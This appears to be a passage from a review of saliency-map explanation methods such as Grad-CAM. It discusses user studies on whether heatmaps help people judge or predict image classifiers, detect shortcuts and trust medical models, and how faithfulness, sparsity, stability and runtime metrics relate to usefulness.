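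These links are based on only 12 classes. The statistical model accounted for differences between participants but not between classes, so it treated about 55 people's answers about one class as separate evidence on that class's maps. One or two unusual classes could produce a significant result.

### Earlier experiments with people

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, had 320 lay users judge whether a ResNet-34 had labelled photographs correctly. About two thirds of the photographs were misclassified, half of those because of deliberately added noise. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw one kind of explanation. These explanations included extremal perturbation, a heatmap method that searches for the small region that best preserves the class score, and a salient-object map, produced by a separate network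 that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

| Explanation | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Salient-object map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference. Results were better on ordinary ImageNet photographs, weighted to match how often the classifier errs in practice. On these, accepting labels by a confidence threshold alone gave 80.8% accuracy, people who saw the confidence reached 84.8%, and the best heatmap group reached 88.8%.

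Nguyen and colleagues then compared people's accuracy with three scores for how well each map located the object. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and the other combinations of method and dataset had correlations between −0.12 and 0.07. They didn't test deletion or insertion scores in this way.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested the deletion metric in experiments with 1,150 people. Participants studied five photographs with the classifier's outputs and heatmaps, then predicted its output for seven new photographs without heatmaps, and repeated this twice. Hiding the heatmaps during the test matters because participants could otherwise guess the output from a heatmap without having learned anything about the classifier.

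The three scenarios used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, one that distinguished two plant families by their leaves, and a ResNet50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Utility is people's accuracy with the maps divided by the accuracy of a group without them, so 1 means no benefit. The control map marked visually striking areas without using the classifier.

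| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

With Grad-CAM, people's accuracy on huskies and wolves reached 84.1% in the last session, compared with 62.9% without maps. None of the methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. If the classifier uses the ears of both species, marking the ears doesn't show which ear shape it associates with each species.

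Methods with better deletion scores did not have higher utility, and if anything had slightly lower utility. Each scenario compared only six methods, so this is weak evidence of a negative relation, but it is good reason to doubt a strong positive one. Scattered maps may help explain this result, since they can score well on deletion but are hard to read.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. If half the predictions are wrong, participants' judgments are right 52.6% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

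In another task, participants saw one map for each of four possible classes, without the class names, and tried to pick the correct class. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Their choices had no meaningful relation to how well the maps located the object.

Participants still valued the explanations. In a low-risk setting, they would on average prefer a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate. In a high-risk setting, the required difference was 10.9 points. Their ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 after they saw their results.

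The most recent evidence is somewhat more favourable to faithfulness metrics. In a pilot study with 33 people, *Keeping Parts Honest* compared its own explanations with those of two classifiers that reason by parts of an object and with a saliency method. Its explanations had a rank correlation of 0.94 on a test of how well they predict the effect of removing a part, compared with at most 0.34 for the other methods. Participants also predicted the classifier's decisions correctly most often with these explanations. But the part-based explanations came with different classifiers, some of which may be easier to predict, and 33 people are too few to settle the question.

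### Finding a shortcut nobody told you about

The husky example suggests that heatmaps are good at exposing shortcuts. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested a harder case, in which the inspector doesn't know what to look for. They planted shortcuts in training images, including a hospital tag on hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of them to the pre-puberty class, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

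They compared heatmaps by structural similarity, on which identical maps score 1. The results for the tag on hand X-rays were as follows:

| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
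| The two networks' maps of an image without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but often also when the network ignored it. An inspector could therefore wrongly conclude that a sound classifier relied on the tag. On images without the tag, guided backpropagation produced similar maps for both networks, so comparing them would not reveal the shortcut. The other methods' maps did differ, but they couldn't mark a tag that wasn't there, and two separately trained networks may produce different maps for harmless reasons. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. However, its approach also compares networks with and without a shortcut, and an inspector often has only one network.

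Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. On a scale of 1 to 5, the median rating for the shortcut network was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not participants knew about possible shortcuts. People who saw SmoothGrad maps without a warning gave the normal network a 4. The maps made people a little more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the faulty network. Only participants who had been warned and used TCAV, which measures reliance on user-chosen concepts, rejected it, with a median of 2.

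This is compatible with the husky result, because every husky or wolf photograph has a background, so the shortcut was visible whenever people studied a map. People cannot notice a tag that is absent from the images they inspect. Rare shortcuts have the same problem. If one appears in 1% of images, a person who looks at 50 random heatmaps has only about a 40% chance of seeing it. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) addresses this by summarising saliency over meaningful segments across many images, and it detected planted shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images.

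Adebayo and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM, but a demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) did. Every training photograph of a car had a white marker in the top-left corner. The network's accuracy was 98% on marked test images and 63% on clean ones. Grad-CAM's peak fell on the marker in all the marked images, and on the same empty corner in 92% of the clean ones. Repeated peaks in an empty corner might alert someone who didn't know about the marker, but the demonstration didn't test this.

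### A confident classifier whose map misses the polyp

A map that peaks in the wrong place can mean a bad map or a bad classifier. In *endoExplain*, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026) studied this problem in colonoscopy images. Their main network, an EfficientNet-B0, had 97.3% accuracy on its test set. They ran it on 1,000 other images with known polyp outlines, and 172 received a score of at least 0.90. For these, they checked whether each heatmap's highest point lay on the polyp, and how far the logit fell when they replaced the top 20% of pixels with the mean colour.

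| Method | Peak outside the polyp | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 50.6% | 0.80 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 62.2% | 0.67 |
| XGrad-CAM | 54.7% | 0.52 |
| HiResCAM | 5.8% | 1.66 |
| Eigen-CAM | 4.1% | 1.69 |
| A spot in the centre of the image | 47.1% | not tested |
| Random values or random pixels | 82.6% | 1.91 |

Every row used the same classifier and images, so the classifier can't explain why the methods differ. Part of the problem must lie in the maps or in how the software made them. An EfficientNet-B0 averages its last feature maps and applies one linear layer, so the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM should therefore produce the same heatmap at that layer. The gap of 45 percentage points between them suggests that the maps came from an earlier layer or that the code has a bug.

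Grad-CAM's failure rate also varied with the trained network, from 10.5% to 93.0% on the same 172 images across nine networks of three designs.

There is also evidence that the classifier may have partly learned to detect dye. Of the 721 positive training images, 702 showed polyps that doctors had lifted and dyed, and only 19 showed ordinary ones. On the test set, the classifier detected 98% of the dyed polyps but only two of the six ordinary ones. All 18 of its false alarms were images of dyed tissue left after a polyp was removed.

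Neither finding shows what the network used in the 172 confident images, which came from the set of ordinary polyps. Deleting the regions marked by HiResCAM and Eigen-CAM lowered the logit about twice as much as deleting those marked by Grad-CAM, which suggests the polyps mattered. But deleting random pixels lowered it even more, perhaps by breaking up the texture. Filling in the polyp from the surrounding tissue, as in the mammogram audit, would be a better test.

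*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) describes a network with high accuracy whose Grad-CAM maps located tumours poorly. The paper concludes that this poor localization doesn't establish whether other features contributed to the predictions.

A peak on the polyp doesn't prove that the classifier is sound either. If the classifier relies on dye but an unfaithful method marks the polyp, the map still looks right. Eigen-CAM ignores the class score, so it could easily do this when the polyp is what stands out most in the image. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes the resulting confirmation bias, in which people accept a map as correct because it marks what they would have used themselves.

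### Whether a useful map has to be faithful

Many researchers would reply that faithfulness is necessary but not sufficient. Lago and colleagues apply this view to medical devices. Their procedure requires a method to pass tests of consistency, plausibility and fidelity (their term for faithfulness) before doctors evaluate its usefulness. *There is More to Attention* (2025) argues instead that plausibility should come first, because the maps are meant for people.

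An unfaithful map can do harm by hiding a classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier reports disease in 100 X-rays. In 80 it relies on the lesion and is correct every time. In the other 20 it relies on a hospital tag and is wrong in ten. A faithful map marks the tag in those 20, so a doctor who rechecks them can catch all ten errors. If the map instead always marks the most lesion-like area, the doctor has no reason to recheck any of the X-rays and misses all ten.

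The experiment by Colin and colleagues supports this argument for tasks that require understanding the classifier. In the husky and wolf task, Grad-CAM clearly helped people, but they did slightly worse with the control map than with no map.

The results of Nguyen and colleagues suggest the opposite for judging labels. People did about as well with the salient-object map, which was also made without using the classifier, as they did with Grad-CAM. To decide whether a photograph shows a bee-eater, a person needs to look at the bird, so any map that highlights the bird is enough. Faithfulness is therefore necessary for learning how the classifier works, but not for every task in which people use its output.

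There is better evidence that wrong advice impairs doctors' performance than that unfaithful heatmaps do. Lago and colleagues cite a study in which readers of medical images did worse when researchers gave them deliberately incorrect computer marks. An unfaithful heatmap is a different kind of error, because it misrepresents the classifier rather than the patient. Researchers could test its effect directly by planting a shortcut in a classifier, then giving one group of doctors faithful maps and another group equally smooth and concise maps that mark the lesion instead. If unfaithful heatmaps mislead doctors, the second group should accept more of the errors that the shortcut causes.

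### What links each metric to usefulness

The case for **sparsity** depends on people understanding concise maps better. Colin and colleagues measured a heatmap's complexity by its file size after JPEG compression. Simpler maps were clearly more useful for the huskies and wolves, but the result for leaves was inconclusive. Kares and colleagues found that more concise maps went with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, provided the sparseness score is read in the right direction. For Grad-CAM, better estimates went with higher entropy, meaning less concise maps. All these comparisons mix concision with other differences between methods or classes. A cleaner experiment would raise the values of one Grad-CAM map to different powers and show each version to a different group of people.

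The evidence on deletion is mixed. Colin and colleagues found no benefit from better deletion scores when comparing methods, but Kares and colleagues found one when comparing classes, for two of three methods. Researchers usually assume that a lower deletion score means a more faithful map, and that people learn more from a more faithful map. They could test the second assumption by blending each Grad-CAM map with the map of an unrelated image in increasing proportions. The deletion score should get steadily worse while the map's texture stays about the same. If the second assumption holds, people's predictions of the classifier's output should also get worse.

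No experiment here shows that **stability** helps people, and the one measured association was negative. Unstable maps may confuse users, but a map that never changes can hide a change in the classifier's evidence. To separate these effects, a tester could train a classifier on two cues and show people the maps for pairs of slightly different images, where the classifier uses the same cue for both images in some pairs and switches cues in others. The useful method is the one whose maps let people tell whether the cue changed, regardless of their trust ratings.

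**Runtime** is the metric most obviously linked to usefulness, because a map that arrives after the decision can't inform it. The effect of shorter delays is an assumption, and computing time is only part of the wait, since people also need time to read the explanation. Lago and colleagues cite a study in which ordinary heatmaps added no reading time, while a more elaborate explanation type took people 140% longer to process. An experiment could give readers one hour to work through a set of cases, delay the same maps by zero, three or 60 seconds, and count the cases finished and the errors caught.
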